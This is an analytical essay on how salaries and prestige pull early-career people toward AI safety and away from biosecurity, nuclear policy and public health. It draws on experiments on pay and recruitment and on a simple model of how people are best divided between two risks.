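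Clay was writing about jobs within AI safety, but the mechanism is also relevant to choosing which risk to work on. AI safety has many more fellowships than biosecurity, so a student can more easily collect credentials that her peers recognise. If one application fails, she can try another programme in the same field, and each one she completes adds a credential that AI employers understand better than a health department would.

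### The standing of frontier companies

In technical circles, AI's prestige depends less on arguments about catastrophe than it does in effective-altruist circles. Researchers admire people who build things that nobody could build before, and much of that work now happens at frontier companies. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a University of Chicago research brief, traces the movement of AI research from universities to large technology firms back to 2013, when Geoffrey Hinton sold a startup to Google and joined the company with two graduate students. The effect has reached people just starting out. In *AI Talent Frenzy Complicates How Universities Retain, Recruit Doctoral Students*, Zucker reports that people on campuses fear missing out.

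Companies can also offer early access to models. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, write that staff have models "months ahead of the public frontier". They cite an OpenAI figure that its median researcher gets 3.1 days' worth of work from AI agents for each day of human labour. They call the resulting concentration of expertise the "Silicon Tower", and say friends and colleagues have left Stanford and the University of Texas to join it.

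Early access to new models gives insiders a practical advantage as well as prestige. A safety researcher at a company can study a dangerous behaviour before the public encounters it, and can use the newest model to work faster. *Model access for third parties* estimates that public models will probably lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. That delay would matter more as models improve faster, and equal access might eventually be worth more to outside groups than ten times the staff.

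Companies sometimes restrict how a model can be used even after releasing it. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's researchers were using the company's Fable model to automate much of their work on new AI, while safeguards stopped outsiders from using it to develop frontier models. An ambitious young researcher might well want to be one of the insiders who can use it that way. Early access is less useful to someone who negotiates treaties or collects sewage samples, so this source of prestige hardly exists in the other fields.

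A company's name can also help with later jobs. An employer who can't easily judge an applicant's research may assume that anyone OpenAI hired is good. Investors seem to judge famous founders similarly. Fortune (2026) describes "huge early stage venture deals" for young AI companies such as Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati founded after serving as OpenAI's chief technology officer. These are extreme cases, and they show little about the value of two years in a junior post. The reputation also draws people back. Axios reports that Weng, a cofounder of Thinking Machines, left for health reasons and to find a more focused job, and was soon on the way back to OpenAI.

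Prestige of this kind can also distort choices among people who all work on AI safety. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, warned in 2026 against rating another senior post at a company above a unique one in a nonprofit or government. If a company loses a candidate for one of its many senior research jobs, it can usually hire someone nearly as good. A government body may leave a unique post empty for a year, so the person who takes it can make a larger difference, although her employer is less well known among her friends.

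### Judgement or imitation

People who defend the pull toward AI can accept much of this and still deny that it is a distortion. They argue that AI has high standing because thoughtful people compared the risks and concluded that AI was the most important. In their view, a field that should have more people should also have more prestige, as medicine does during an epidemic.

The history of 80,000 Hours partly supports this reply. The organisation put AI first in 2016, years before ChatGPT made the subject fashionable and before frontier companies made their staff rich, so today's money and fame can't have caused that ranking. It has also published its reasons and said that new information about AI's likely course could change its ranking. Arden Koehler, who works at 80,000 Hours, answered the charge that it had stopped comparing causes by arguing that any organisation trying to do good has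 to aim at some intermediate goal.

A judgement that a few people made carefully in 2016 can spread by imitation, so later followers may not have thought it through themselves. They may still end up in the right field, just as a patient can benefit from following a good doctor's orders without knowing the reasons for them. But if the reasons for choosing the field weaken, for example because it has filled up, people who only copied the choice may not notice and keep entering it.

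The EA Survey results are consistent with members having reasoned their way to prioritising AI, and also with their having adopted that priority from one another. Members who accept certain philosophical ideas, such as the overriding importance of the very long-term future, tend to give AI a higher priority, but they may have picked up the ideas and the priority together from the same friends. Those who prioritise AI are also less inclined to think the movement should defer to mainstream experts, which is evidence against conformity with those experts but not against conformity with other members. Engaged members may favour AI because they have heard more of the arguments, because they have absorbed the group's opinions, or because people who disagreed lost interest and left.

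Effective altruists' rating of animal welfare has risen steadily alongside their rating of AI, although no animal charity can offer staff shares in a company worth over a trillion dollars. Money is evidently not the only influence on their priorities, but they could still be adopting them from each other.

Better evidence would come from situations in which judgement and imitation lead to different behaviour:

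- Researchers could ask people for their own priorities and for their guesses about everyone else's. If many privately rate biosecurity first but believe their peers rank it far below AI, social pressure may be holding them back. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a survey with both questions, but a commenter with data from another survey found its results surprisingly skewed, so its respondents may have been unusual.
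- A survey that followed the same people over time could record what changed their minds. Considered judgement should respond to news about the risks, such as a dangerous new ability in AI models or a cheaper way to make a virus. Imitation should respond more to an announcement by a respected organisation that contains no new facts.
- Employers could compare applications for prestigious and obscure jobs that do similar good at similar pay. Someone who chose AI safety for its importance should be nearly as willing to run payroll at a short-staffed AI group as to do research at a famous one, allowing for skill and taste.

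The 2025 shift at 80,000 Hours is a partial natural experiment, because it changed the advice some graduates saw much more than it did for others. But AI was advancing quickly at the same time, and 80,000 Hours gave that progress as its reason for the shift. Simply counting career changes before and after the announcement would not separate the effect of the advice from the effect of news about AI. How much prestige has changed people's choices is also a separate question from where that prestige comes from.

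### Disapproval, dissent and other kinds of standing

Frontier AI companies also have strong critics within the circles that admire them. Some people in effective altruism think that building more capable AI endangers everyone, and that safety researchers who join these companies lend them respectability. In the discussion of *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, one commenter objected that the 80,000 Hours job board listed dozens of openings at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including jobs outside safety. 80,000 Hours itself says that people can do a lot of accidental harm at AI companies. A graduate who takes a job at one may therefore impress former classmates but disappoint some friends in AI safety.

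The disapproval has become more organised. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that in November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to stop frontier development, citing the danger of cyberattacks and catastrophe. A job at one of these companies carries little prestige among people who support the lawsuit.

Some company employees share these worries. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a petition on "pacing the frontier". Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed the criticism. OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi interprets as a sign that the company will tolerate only limited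 dissent.

Dissent can also make a company job more appealing, because it suggests that insiders have influence. Top researchers are so scarce that executives have to listen to them. Curi reports that OpenAI's employees say they helped move the company toward supporting regulation, and that its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticised. A new graduate would have far less leverage, and even established researchers can fail. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Google signed a deal with the Pentagon despite a long campaign against it inside the company, which included a lunch with the chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

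Some academics see more honour in staying out of AI companies. Chandar and Frazier decided against working for them, and warn that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern AI if professors and students keep leaving universities. A university post gives researchers independence, which their colleagues respect. It also lets a virologist or a historian of nuclear strategy build a reputation among people unfamiliar with AI safety fellowships.

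Nuclear and public-health work have long had their own honours. The Nobel Peace Prize went to organisations opposed to nuclear weapons in 1985, 1995, 2017 and 2024. The Scoville Fellowship is a recognised way into Washington's security institutions, and the CDC's "disease detective" service has trained many leaders of American public health, including Tom Frieden, who directed the CDC from 2009 to 2017. A senator's foreign-policy adviser or the head of a state health department would probably be more impressed by either of these than by a research fellowship in AI safety.

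Respect earned in other fields doesn't transfer easily to AI safety. A person with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, said several people in AI safety had told them that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound to fit in. This is one person's experience, and they pointed out that public-health staff constantly have to act on new problems with too little information. But a graduate who hears such remarks may conclude that she could move from AI to public health later, but would find it hard to move from public health to AI.

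## How far pay and prestige change what people choose

Even a very large pay gap can change few decisions. Many people who go into AI would do so for equal pay, and many who work on pandemics or arms control would turn down a higher salary in AI. Only the people between these two groups respond to the gap, so its effect depends on how many of them there are.

### A graduate's choice as an inequality

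The theory of compensating differentials treats a job as a bundle. A worker weighs the pay against everything else she likes or dislikes about the job, so employers with attractive work can fill their posts for less. Suppose our graduate is choosing between an AI job (A) and a biosecurity job (B). She takes the AI job if

α ln(W_A / W_B) + β(E_A − E_B) + γ(M_A − M_B) > T

W is her pay after tax, E is the esteem the job brings her, and M is how much good she thinks the work does. The weights α, β and γ measure how much she cares about each. T covers every other reason to prefer biosecurity, such as enjoying laboratory work. The logarithm means each doubling of pay counts equally, so an extra $10,000 matters more to someone on $50,000 than to someone on $300,000.

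The table applies this to three invented graduates. AI pays 1.9 times as much, which is roughly the gap between similar biology jobs at Anthropic and RAND. If α is 1, this adds 0.64 to the left side. Esteem adds another 0.1, and T is 0.2.

| Her view of the work, γ(M_A − M_B) | Total when AI pays 1.9 times as much | Total at equal pay |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more good (+0.2) | 0.94, chooses AI | 0.30, chooses AI |
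| Biosecurity does more good (−0.3) | 0.44, chooses AI | −0.20, chooses biosecurity |
| Biosecurity does much more good (−0.6) | 0.14, chooses biosecurity | −0.50, chooses biosecurity |

Pay changes only the middle graduate's choice. She would stay in biosecurity if AI paid less than about 1.5 times as much, so she is willing to give up a third of the AI salary but not half. If AI still pays more, removing the esteem term changes none of the graduates' choices, though it would matter to someone closer to the threshold.

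Pay can also affect people's choices through M. One member of the effective-altruist movement reported that several promising colleagues had left its nonprofits for much better-paid jobs so they could donate the extra money. Pay changed what they did, but they may have cared about doing good as much as before.

Salaries alone don't show how much pay people will give up for attractive work, because the most able people tend to get both better pay and better conditions. The economist Scott Stern avoided this problem by comparing the job offers each biologist received. Employers that let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered lower salaries. Stern found this pattern only when he compared offers to the same person, which suggests that differences in ability had been hiding it.

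A virologist with offers from a university and a company may face a similar trade-off. But Stern compared what employers offer, which doesn't show how many biologists would have switched jobs if the pay gap had doubled.

### Expected earnings and choice of degree

Students who expect to earn a lot in a field often like the field too, so it is hard to tell which reason drew them to it. In *Determinants of College Major Choice*, Wiswall and Zafar (2011) tried to separate the two with an experiment on 488 New York University undergraduates. Each student estimated their chances of graduating in each of four groups of subjects and of dropping out, and what they would earn in each case. Wiswall and Zafar then showed them what Americans with those degrees actually earned and asked for their estimates again.

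On average, students overestimated the earnings of women with degrees in economics or business by 31 percent. They revised their expectations of their own pay, and many revised their plans too. They gave the two sets of answers only minutes apart, too little time for their interests to change, so the change in plans probably came from the change in expected pay.

Expected pay had a small effect on which subjects students expected to choose. Wiswall and Zafar first compared different students before the experiment. Those who expected 1 percent more pay in a subject, relative to the humanities, rated their relative chance of choosing it about 1.6 percent higher. When they compared each student's answers before and after the new information, the figure fell to 0.15 percent, which was not statistically significant. Leaving out people with extreme revisions raised it to 0.275 percent, which was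 significant. In a fuller model that included lifetime earnings and dislike of risk, the effect of 1 percent more pay was only 0.04 to 0.06 percent for most subjects.

The next table applies each estimate to a hypothetical field that raises its pay by 90 percent. The students saw much smaller changes in pay, so the results are only rough illustrations.

| Estimate | Effect of 1% more pay | Effect of 90% more pay |
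|---|---|---|
| Different students compared | 1.6% | 2.8 times the relative chance |
| Same student, without extreme revisions | 0.275% | 19% higher relative chance |
| Same student, everyone included | 0.15% | 10% higher relative chance |
| Model of lifetime earnings | about 0.05% | 3% higher chance |

A survey comparing people in AI with people in biosecurity could contain the same error as the top row. If the AI group expected higher pay and also found AI more interesting, a simple comparison would count the effect of interest as part of the effect of pay, and could overstate the influence of pay tenfold.

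Most of the variation in students' plans came from what Wiswall and Zafar call tastes, a term that covers everything they didn't measure. That probably includes parents' approval, friends' opinions and the wish to do useful work. Their result therefore puts an upper limit on how much pay can have mattered to these students, but not on how much prestige did.

People may respond more when a pay gap is real and lasting. *College Majors* (Patnaik, Wiswall and Zafar, 2020) reviews a study of Israeli kibbutzim, communities that had shared income equally and then began to pay members according to productivity. After the change, the share of young people who earned a bachelor's degree rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the share with a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics rose by 3.8 points. The new pay gap changed what some young people chose, but most did not respond to it.

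The same review cites a field experiment at an American state university, in which learning what graduates in a field earned made students significantly more likely to choose it. It also cites evidence that students exposed to high unemployment choose better-paid subjects. The cuts at the CDC could therefore push graduates toward AI even if the salary gap stayed the same, by making public health jobs look less secure.

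### Advertised pay in Mexico

Pay seems to matter much more when people decide whether to accept a job than when they choose a degree. In 2011 the Mexican government set out to hire 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, used the recruitment drive to test the effect of pay. The government advertised 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) at 65 randomly chosen sites and 3,750 pesos at another 41.

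*The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* is a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. It reports that 42.9 percent of people offered a job at the lower wage accepted, compared with 58 percent of those offered a third more, so acceptances also rose by about a third. Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that raising the wage by 1 percent increases the number of people willing to work for the employer by about 2 percent.

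That is many times the effect on choice of degree at New York University. Part of the reason is that people deciding on one job can usually fall back on similar jobs, whereas choosing a subject means choosing what to do for years. The average Mexican applicant had last earned 4,276 pesos a month, so the lower offer was a pay cut for a typical applicant and the higher one was a raise.

People enter AI both by choosing what to study and by choosing between job offers. A second-year student deciding between virology and computer science resembles the New York students, and expected pay may influence her choice only a little. A trained virologist with offers from SecureBio and Anthropic resembles the Mexican applicants, and pay could well decide which offer she accepts. If so, differences in pay affect who employs people with useful skills more than they affect which skills people learn.

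Higher pay also helped fill unattractive posts in Mexico. Each extra ten kilometres from home lowered the acceptance rate by 2.7 percentage points at the lower wage but barely changed it at the higher one.

In Mexico, the higher government wage attracted applicants who scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an intelligence test and had earned 22 percent more in their previous jobs. They also scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about public-service motivation, which suggests that the higher wage did not attract less public-spirited people. Dal Bó and colleagues did not track how well the recruits performed.

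### Advertised pay in Uganda

*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) reports an experiment in Uganda with less reassuring results. BRAC, a large development organisation, was recruiting women as part-time health promoters, who visit households, give health advice and sell products such as soap and rehydration salts. Deserranno varied what the recruitment leaflets said about earnings. Some women read that they could earn up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), some up to 30,000, and others at least 7,000 (J-PAL, *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*). The job was the same in every village, and existing promoters' incomes varied widely.

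The highest pay figure attracted 36 percent more applicants, about three for each vacancy instead of two. But women who had already volunteered in health were less likely to apply when they saw that figure. A separate group of 6,845 women gave only their impressions of the job. Of those in the comparison group, 40 percent thought the job put earning money ahead of helping the community, and the high figure raised that share by 7 percentage points. Deserranno concludes that people treated pay as information about a job they had never heard of, and that the most public-spirited women took high pay as a sign that the job did less for their neighbours.

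After two years, promoters who had seen the highest figure were 14 percentage points more likely to have quit than those who had seen the lowest, and they had carried out fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers. The leaflets may have selected less committed people, as Deserranno argues, but some promoters may also have quit because they earned less than they had hoped. A woman who earned 30,000 shillings would have had this reason to leave if she had hoped for 200,000, but not if she had expected 7,000.

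### Career prospects in Zambia

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that avoids this problem. In 2010 Zambia's government was creating a new civil-service job, the community health assistant, and wanted two in each of 167 rural communities across 48 districts. In half of the districts, recruitment posters advertised the chance to advance to jobs such as nurse or clinical officer and to have contact with "experts in medical fields". In the other half, they advertised the chance to help family and neighbours and to be "a respected leader in your community".

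None of the posters mentioned pay. The government trained all its recruits together for a year and told them about the same career opportunities, and by the end the two groups described the job's benefits in much the same way. Later differences in their work therefore probably came from who had applied.

Applicants drawn by the career posters had better school results, and 25 percent of them hoped for a higher-ranked health job, compared with 19 percent of the other applicants. On average they also scored slightly lower on concern for the community, though that difference could easily be due to chance. There was no such difference among the most able applicants, and the panels that chose the health workers mostly picked able people.

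These recruits made 29 percent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In their areas, 30 percent more women gave birth at health centres, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25 percent.

Ashraf and colleagues explain this with an inequality of their own. A person applies if

pU − c > V

where p is her chance of getting the job, U its value to her, c the cost of applying and V the value of her best alternative. U includes material rewards and the satisfaction of helping people. Able people have better alternatives, so they apply only if they care a lot about the work.

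As an example that leaves out p and c, suppose the satisfaction of helping is worth between 0 and 40, varying from person to person. An able person's alternative is worth 100 and a less able person's is worth 60. If the job's material rewards are worth 50, no able people apply, and less able people apply only if helping is worth more than 10 to them. If better prospects raise the material rewards to 70, able people apply if helping is worth more than 30 to them, and all the less able people apply. The average applicant may now care less about helping, but the able newcomers care a great deal, so an employer that can identify them can hire people who are both able and committed.

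This experiment comes closest to a test of prestige among those described here, because some posters offered membership of the medical profession and others offered respect at home. The posters offering professional standing attracted applicants of higher ability, but neither kind drew significantly more applicants than the other. The posters also changed expectations of future pay, so the experiment can't separate the effect of standing from that of money.

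### Why these experiments disagree

Women in Uganda learned something about an unfamiliar job from the leaflets. Mexican applicants already knew roughly what a government post was, so they could infer less about its purpose from a higher salary. Graduates are more like the Mexican applicants when they consider Anthropic and OpenAI, because they already know a good deal about both companies. They probably know less about a new biosecurity nonprofit and might infer more from its salaries.

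The employers also differed in how many applicants they could choose from. Mexico had more than six for each post and Zambia more than seven, while BRAC had only two or three and so could do little to screen out people who applied mainly for the money. An AI safety organisation with 670 applicants for one job can screen much more selectively, provided it can recognise commitment in an application.

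The studies may also disagree partly because they measured motivation differently. Deserranno looked at whether women had volunteered before, which takes time and effort. The Mexican and Zambian studies relied largely on what applicants said about themselves, and people who want a job have a reason to say they care about the work. The Zambian result is still hard to dismiss as exaggeration, because Ashraf and colleagues also measured the health of the children these workers visited.

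Changes in recruitment don't always have such effects. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a set of slides on improving health services that track contagious diseases, reports that financial incentives and monitoring by local communities made a difference but that changes in recruitment did little.

All of these jobs paid modestly by the standards of a frontier AI company, and none offered shares, so the experiments can't show what happens when one employer pays several times as much as another. But they are evidence against the assumption that people who respond to money must care less about the work.

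### Graduates in finance and academics in AI

Investment banking is probably the closest older parallel to AI, since it also pays talented graduates far more than most alternatives and has long been prestigious on campus. The economist Paul Oyer studied Stanford business graduates and found that many more went straight to Wall Street when the stock market had done well during their studies. Students could not choose when the market would rise, so classes that graduated in good years were probably much like those that graduated in bad ones. The difference in their first jobs therefore came from market conditions rather than from differences in taste.

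But a rising market increases both pay and the number of openings, and Oyer's comparison doesn't separate their effects. Any attempt to explain career choices by Anthropic's share price has the same problem, because the company hires more people as it becomes more valuable.

Academics who leave universities for AI companies face a choice even closer to our graduate's. Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues tracked these moves and found a growing net flow into industry, especially from elite universities. Researchers were more likely to leave if they worked on deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, or if other scientists often cited their work. We would expect this pattern if companies were outbidding universities for the people they most wanted, but also if the best researchers wanted the computing power and data that only companies had. The same move brings higher pay, more prestige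 and better tools, so counting departures can't show which of them mattered.

### Direct evidence from catastrophic-risk careers

Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of pay or prestige on the choice between AI, biosecurity, nuclear policy and public health. The available evidence consists of surveys about motives, exit interviews and individual stories.

The Coefficient Giving survey of what led people into AI safety covers only people who entered the field, not those who considered it and chose something else. The exit surveys from the American nuclear weapons complex describe engineers and weapons staff more than arms-control analysts. Many who left for better pay may have gone to energy or software companies without any interest in AI risk.

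Stated motives are also unreliable. Someone who left a pandemic charity for an AI company may honestly say that AI is more important, yet might have stayed if the charity had paid the same. She never had to make that choice, so she may not know what she would have done. People in a movement that admires sacrifice have a reason to understate how much money mattered to them.

Rejected offers would be better evidence, since they show what people gave up. Chandar and Frazier explained why they stayed out of AI companies, but two academics who published their reasons are hardly typical. Employers know who turned them down and often know where those people went. If biosecurity nonprofits pooled their records for a few years, they could count how many candidates turned them down for AI jobs and compare the salaries offered, though they would still miss people who never applied.

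Moves from biosecurity or nuclear policy into AI are hard to count because some people, like the biologists at Anthropic, keep working on the same risk after moving. A useful count would have to record both who employs people and what they work on.

The Scoville Fellowship pays the same whichever risk a fellow works on, so comparing its applicants with other graduates would help show how much starting salaries draw people to AI. Nobody appears to have made this comparison. If the applicants have shifted toward AI as quickly as other graduates have, the salary in a first job can't be the main reason for the shift. Money could still matter, because applicants might expect AI to pay better later.

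### A study that could separate pay from prestige

A better study would adapt the New York experiment. Researchers would recruit final-year students and recent graduates whose skills are useful in at least two of the fields. For each field, participants would estimate their chance of working in it two years later, what they would earn, how much their peers and future employers would respect the work, and how much good they would do.

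The researchers would then randomly divide the participants into four groups. The first would see accurate pay figures for people with their skills, the second would see survey results on how employers and peers rate each field, the third would see both, and the fourth would see neither. Everyone would then estimate their chances again, and the researchers would follow them for five years to see which jobs they took. Asking again how much good each field does would help show whether people take high pay as a sign that the work is important or, as some women in Uganda did, that it is unimportant.

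If 20 percent of participants would otherwise enter biosecurity and the new information raised that to 25 percent, the study would need about 1,100 people with the information and 1,100 without it to detect the increase by the usual statistical standards. The same 2,200 people could serve for both tests, because half would see the pay figures and half would see the ratings. Far fewer than 2,200 junior biosecurity jobs open in a year, so the study would have to recruit at several universities, probably over several years.

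Information about pay changes beliefs, though, and graduates who already know that AI pays more may not react to exact figures. Funders could test the effect of actual pay by following the Mexican design and advertising otherwise identical biosecurity fellowships at $60,000 on some randomly chosen campuses and $80,000 on others. They could then record who applies, who accepts, and what candidates who are rejected or decline do instead. If the higher stipend mostly attracted people who would otherwise have gone into AI, pay would be moving people between risks. If it mostly attracted people from consulting or medicine, AI's higher pay would matter less than it seems to.

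### Why early choices last

A poor choice of field at 23 matters much more if it is hard to change fields at 35. The New York experiment suggests that switching becomes harder even before graduation. In its before-and-after comparison, expected pay had nearly twice as large an effect among first- and second-year students as in the whole sample, which Wiswall and Zafar attribute to the growing difficulty of changing subject.

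Specialised skills are one reason people stay in their field. Patnaik and colleagues cite a study of German apprentices which found that workers whose occupation matched their training earned 10 to 12 percent more than those who had gone into something else. A loss of that size would discourage many moves, but it is small beside the pay gap between AI companies and most biosecurity employers. Moving from biosecurity to AI is also easier than moving the other way. A virologist can use her training at an AI company that tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, while a machine-learning engineer who wants to handle live viruses first needs years of laboratory work.

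People also make these commitments without knowing much about where they will lead. In one study that Patnaik and colleagues review, students had resolved only about a third of their uncertainty about their future income by the end of college. A graduate who chooses a doctorate in epidemiology may spend five years preparing for jobs in the field before she learns what they pay and whether she likes them.

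Contacts build up in the same way. After three years in AI safety, our graduate's referees, former colleagues and friends mostly work there, and they tell her about jobs. SecureBio's referral bonus suggests how much employers rely on such connections. She could make new contacts in biosecurity, but for a while she would be competing with people who already had them.

Early-career people who have to repay private loans in full are drawn to company salaries and afraid to take nonprofit ones, but the prospect of public-service loan forgiveness can keep people at a nonprofit or in government.

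Family money probably matters too. In American data reported by Patnaik and colleagues, about 29 percent of graduates whose parents had no degree studied business, compared with 19 percent of those whose parents both had one. For fine arts, the figures were 2 and 8 percent. These families differ in many ways besides income, but the pattern is consistent with people choosing safer incomes when they have no family support. A low-paid field may therefore first lose graduates without family money, however much they care about its work.

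A first job can also shape a whole career, even when none of these pressures is obvious. Oyer found that business graduates who went straight to Wall Street because the market was strong were more likely to be working there many years later. Graduates with much the same education who entered a weak market often never went to work there.

Spending habits make high pay hard to give up. In the earlier example, the graduate would take home $189,000 in salary from Anthropic or $90,000 from SecureBio. If she buys a home in San Francisco that costs $6,000 a month, a local nonprofit job with the same take-home pay as SecureBio's would leave her $18,000 a year for everything else. Before buying the home, she could have lived on that pay without much difficulty.

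High early pay can also make a later move easier. If she keeps her living costs at $60,000 a year, she can save about $387,000 from three years of Anthropic salary, even if her shares end up worthless. Those savings would add $50,000 a year to a nonprofit salary for more than seven years.

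## When the pull toward AI puts too few people on other risks

Whether the pull toward AI does harm depends on how people would otherwise have divided themselves among the risks and which division would reduce total risk the most. A small model helps separate these two questions.

### A model with two risks

Suppose the benefit of work on a risk grows with the logarithm of the number of people doing it, as in Cotton-Barratt's law of logarithmic returns. If N people work in AI safety and M in biosecurity, their total benefit is

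B = a ln N + b ln M

The coefficient a is the size of the risk from AI multiplied by its tractability, meaning the share of the risk that doubling the field would remove. The coefficient b is the same for biology. One more person adds about a/N in AI safety or b/M in biosecurity. Total benefit is highest when these two amounts are equal, because otherwise moving someone to the field with the larger amount would raise it. So the best division is

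N / M = a / b

Ajeya Cotra estimates existential risk at 20 to 30 percent from AI and 1 to 3 percent from biology. At the midpoints of 25 and 2 percent, the best division is 12.5 people in AI safety for each person in biosecurity if the two risks are equally tractable. If biology is three times as tractable, the best ratio is 25 to 6, or about 4 to 1. Cotra thinks biology is more tractable but gave no number, so the factor of three is a guess.

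Now suppose that pay and prestige triple the ratio of people in AI safety to people in biosecurity. This is also an invented figure, and a larger response than most experiments on pay would suggest. The table shows the result for three starting points. Its last column gives the percentage change in the size of both fields that would change total benefit by the same amount.

| Division without the pull | Best division | Division with the pull | Good an entrant does in biosecurity, relative to AI safety | Effect of the pull |
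|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 to 1 | 12.5 to 1 | 37.5 to 1 | 3.0 times | like losing 3% of people |
| 4 to 1 | 12.5 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 0.96 times | like gaining 6% |
| 4 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 2.9 times | like losing 7% |

In the first row, people would have divided themselves ideally between the fields without the pull, which leaves biosecurity so understaffed that a new person does three times as much good there. In the second row, too few people would have chosen AI without the pull, perhaps because the danger seemed abstract or they liked laboratory work, and the same pull almost exactly corrects the shortage. Anyone who thinks AI's importance justifies its appeal can accept the whole model and believe the second row describes the world.

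The total loss in the first row is small even though the choice matters a great deal to each entrant. Of the 1,350 people in the two fields, the pull moves 65 from biosecurity to AI safety. The first to leave cause almost no loss, because an entrant did equal good in either field at the start. Only the last would have done nearly three times as much good by staying. But the actual loss may be larger than the modeled one, because biosecurity would shrink from 100 people to 35, and a field that small might have nobody working on some essential problem.

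### How many people work on each risk

The post *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* cites an estimate that about 160 people work full time on reducing existential risk from biology. The most detailed count for AI, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, found about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 of them in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. Its author estimated 400 in 2022.

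The AI count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* is probably too low. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made an intuitive guess at each organisation's size. Readers thought dozens of organisations were missing. One noticed that the estimates for past years had risen since the 2022 version and suggested the true figure might be 50 to 100 percent higher. The author replied that part of the rise came from a simpler method, which assumes each organisation has always been its current size.

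The 2025 count has an obvious gap at frontier companies. It lists about 105 safety and governance staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that Olson's rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) was about 373 people at those three companies and xAI, including roughly 200 at OpenAI. Using that figure would raise the total for AI safety to nearly 1,400. Another year of growth at the count's rates, 21 percent for technical staff and about 30 percent for the rest, would also bring it to about that level. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* gives the highest estimate, saying that only "a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI.

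The next table puts these headcounts into the model, with 160 people in biosecurity throughout and 3,000 standing in for "a few thousand".

| People in AI safety | Number per person in biosecurity | Good an entrant does in biosecurity, relative to AI safety, at equal tractability | The same, if biology is three times as tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 6.9 | 0.55 times | 1.7 times |
| 1,400 | 8.8 | 0.70 times | 2.1 times |
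| 2,200 | 13.8 | 1.1 times | 3.3 times |
| 3,000 | 18.8 | 1.5 times | 4.5 times |

If AI safety and biosecurity are equally tractable, they are in balance when AI safety has 2,000 people. AI safety is short of people if it has fewer than that, and biosecurity is short if AI safety has more. Published estimates fall on both sides of 2,000, so headcounts can't show which field is short without an assumption about tractability. If biosecurity is three times as tractable, a new person does more good there on every estimate.

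The risk estimates are at least as uncertain as the headcounts. If the risks are equally tractable, Cotra's ranges put the best division of people between 6.7 to 1 (20 percent against 3) and 30 to 1 (30 percent against 1). The 6.7 to 1 ratio nearly matches the division in the top row of the table. At 30 to 1, even 3,000 people in AI safety would be too few.

### Who counts as working on pandemics

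The figure of 160 leaves out people for whom biosecurity is only part of the job, and people whose work helps against the worst pandemics without being aimed at them. Far more work goes into preventing and mitigating outbreaks in general. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* cites an April 2024 estimate that the world spends around $130 billion a year on it, and puts American biodefence spending at $27 billion in 2026. It also says that little of this work specifically targets the most catastrophic pandemics.

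Even a small contribution from the wider public health field could mean that biosecurity is not short of people. With 1,100 people in AI safety and biology three times as tractable, the best number in biosecurity is about 264. If the world's epidemiologists, vaccine makers and laboratory inspectors together did as much about the worst pandemics as 104 specialists, the shortage would disappear. The case for moving people into biosecurity on these figures therefore depends on ordinary public health doing very little about an engineered pathogen designed to defeat it. That may be true of some threats, but a better vaccine factory or a habit of wearing masks would help against many others.

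Similarly, many researchers at universities and companies spend some of their time on AI safety, and the count of 1,100 leaves most of them out.

Nuclear policy is harder to include in this comparison because Cotra gave no estimate for nuclear war. If its existential risk were 0.2 percent, a tenth of the midpoint for biology, and equally tractable, the best division would have one person in nuclear policy for every 10 in biosecurity and 125 in AI safety. Biosecurity has 160 people today, so nuclear policy would have only 16. 80,000 Hours guesses that several hundred people in nuclear policy already contribute to decisions affecting the risk.

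Few people would accept that conclusion, because a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity. Similarly, 80,000 Hours notes that a biological catastrophe could kill billions without causing extinction. Someone who cares mainly about deaths in her own lifetime should use different coefficients from someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, and will usually want more people working on pandemics and nuclear war.

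An older comparison put 18 percent of engaged effective altruists in AI alignment and 4 percent in biosecurity, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that AI was only about three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. On those numbers, an entrant would have done 1.5 times as much good in biosecurity as in AI alignment. AI safety has since grown several times over, and Cotra rates AI as much more dangerous relative to biology than Ord did, so the comparison is now mostly of historical interest.

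### The case for moving generalists to biosecurity

Cotra's October 2025 argument was about generalists, meaning people who are good at operations, writing, conceptual research or getting things done. She thought AI safety had few straightforward projects for them, especially outside technical research. Her examples of such projects in biosecurity were detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing ways to sterilise air and surfaces. It is much easier to check that masks have been bought and stored than to know whether a paper on AI policy has made anyone safer.

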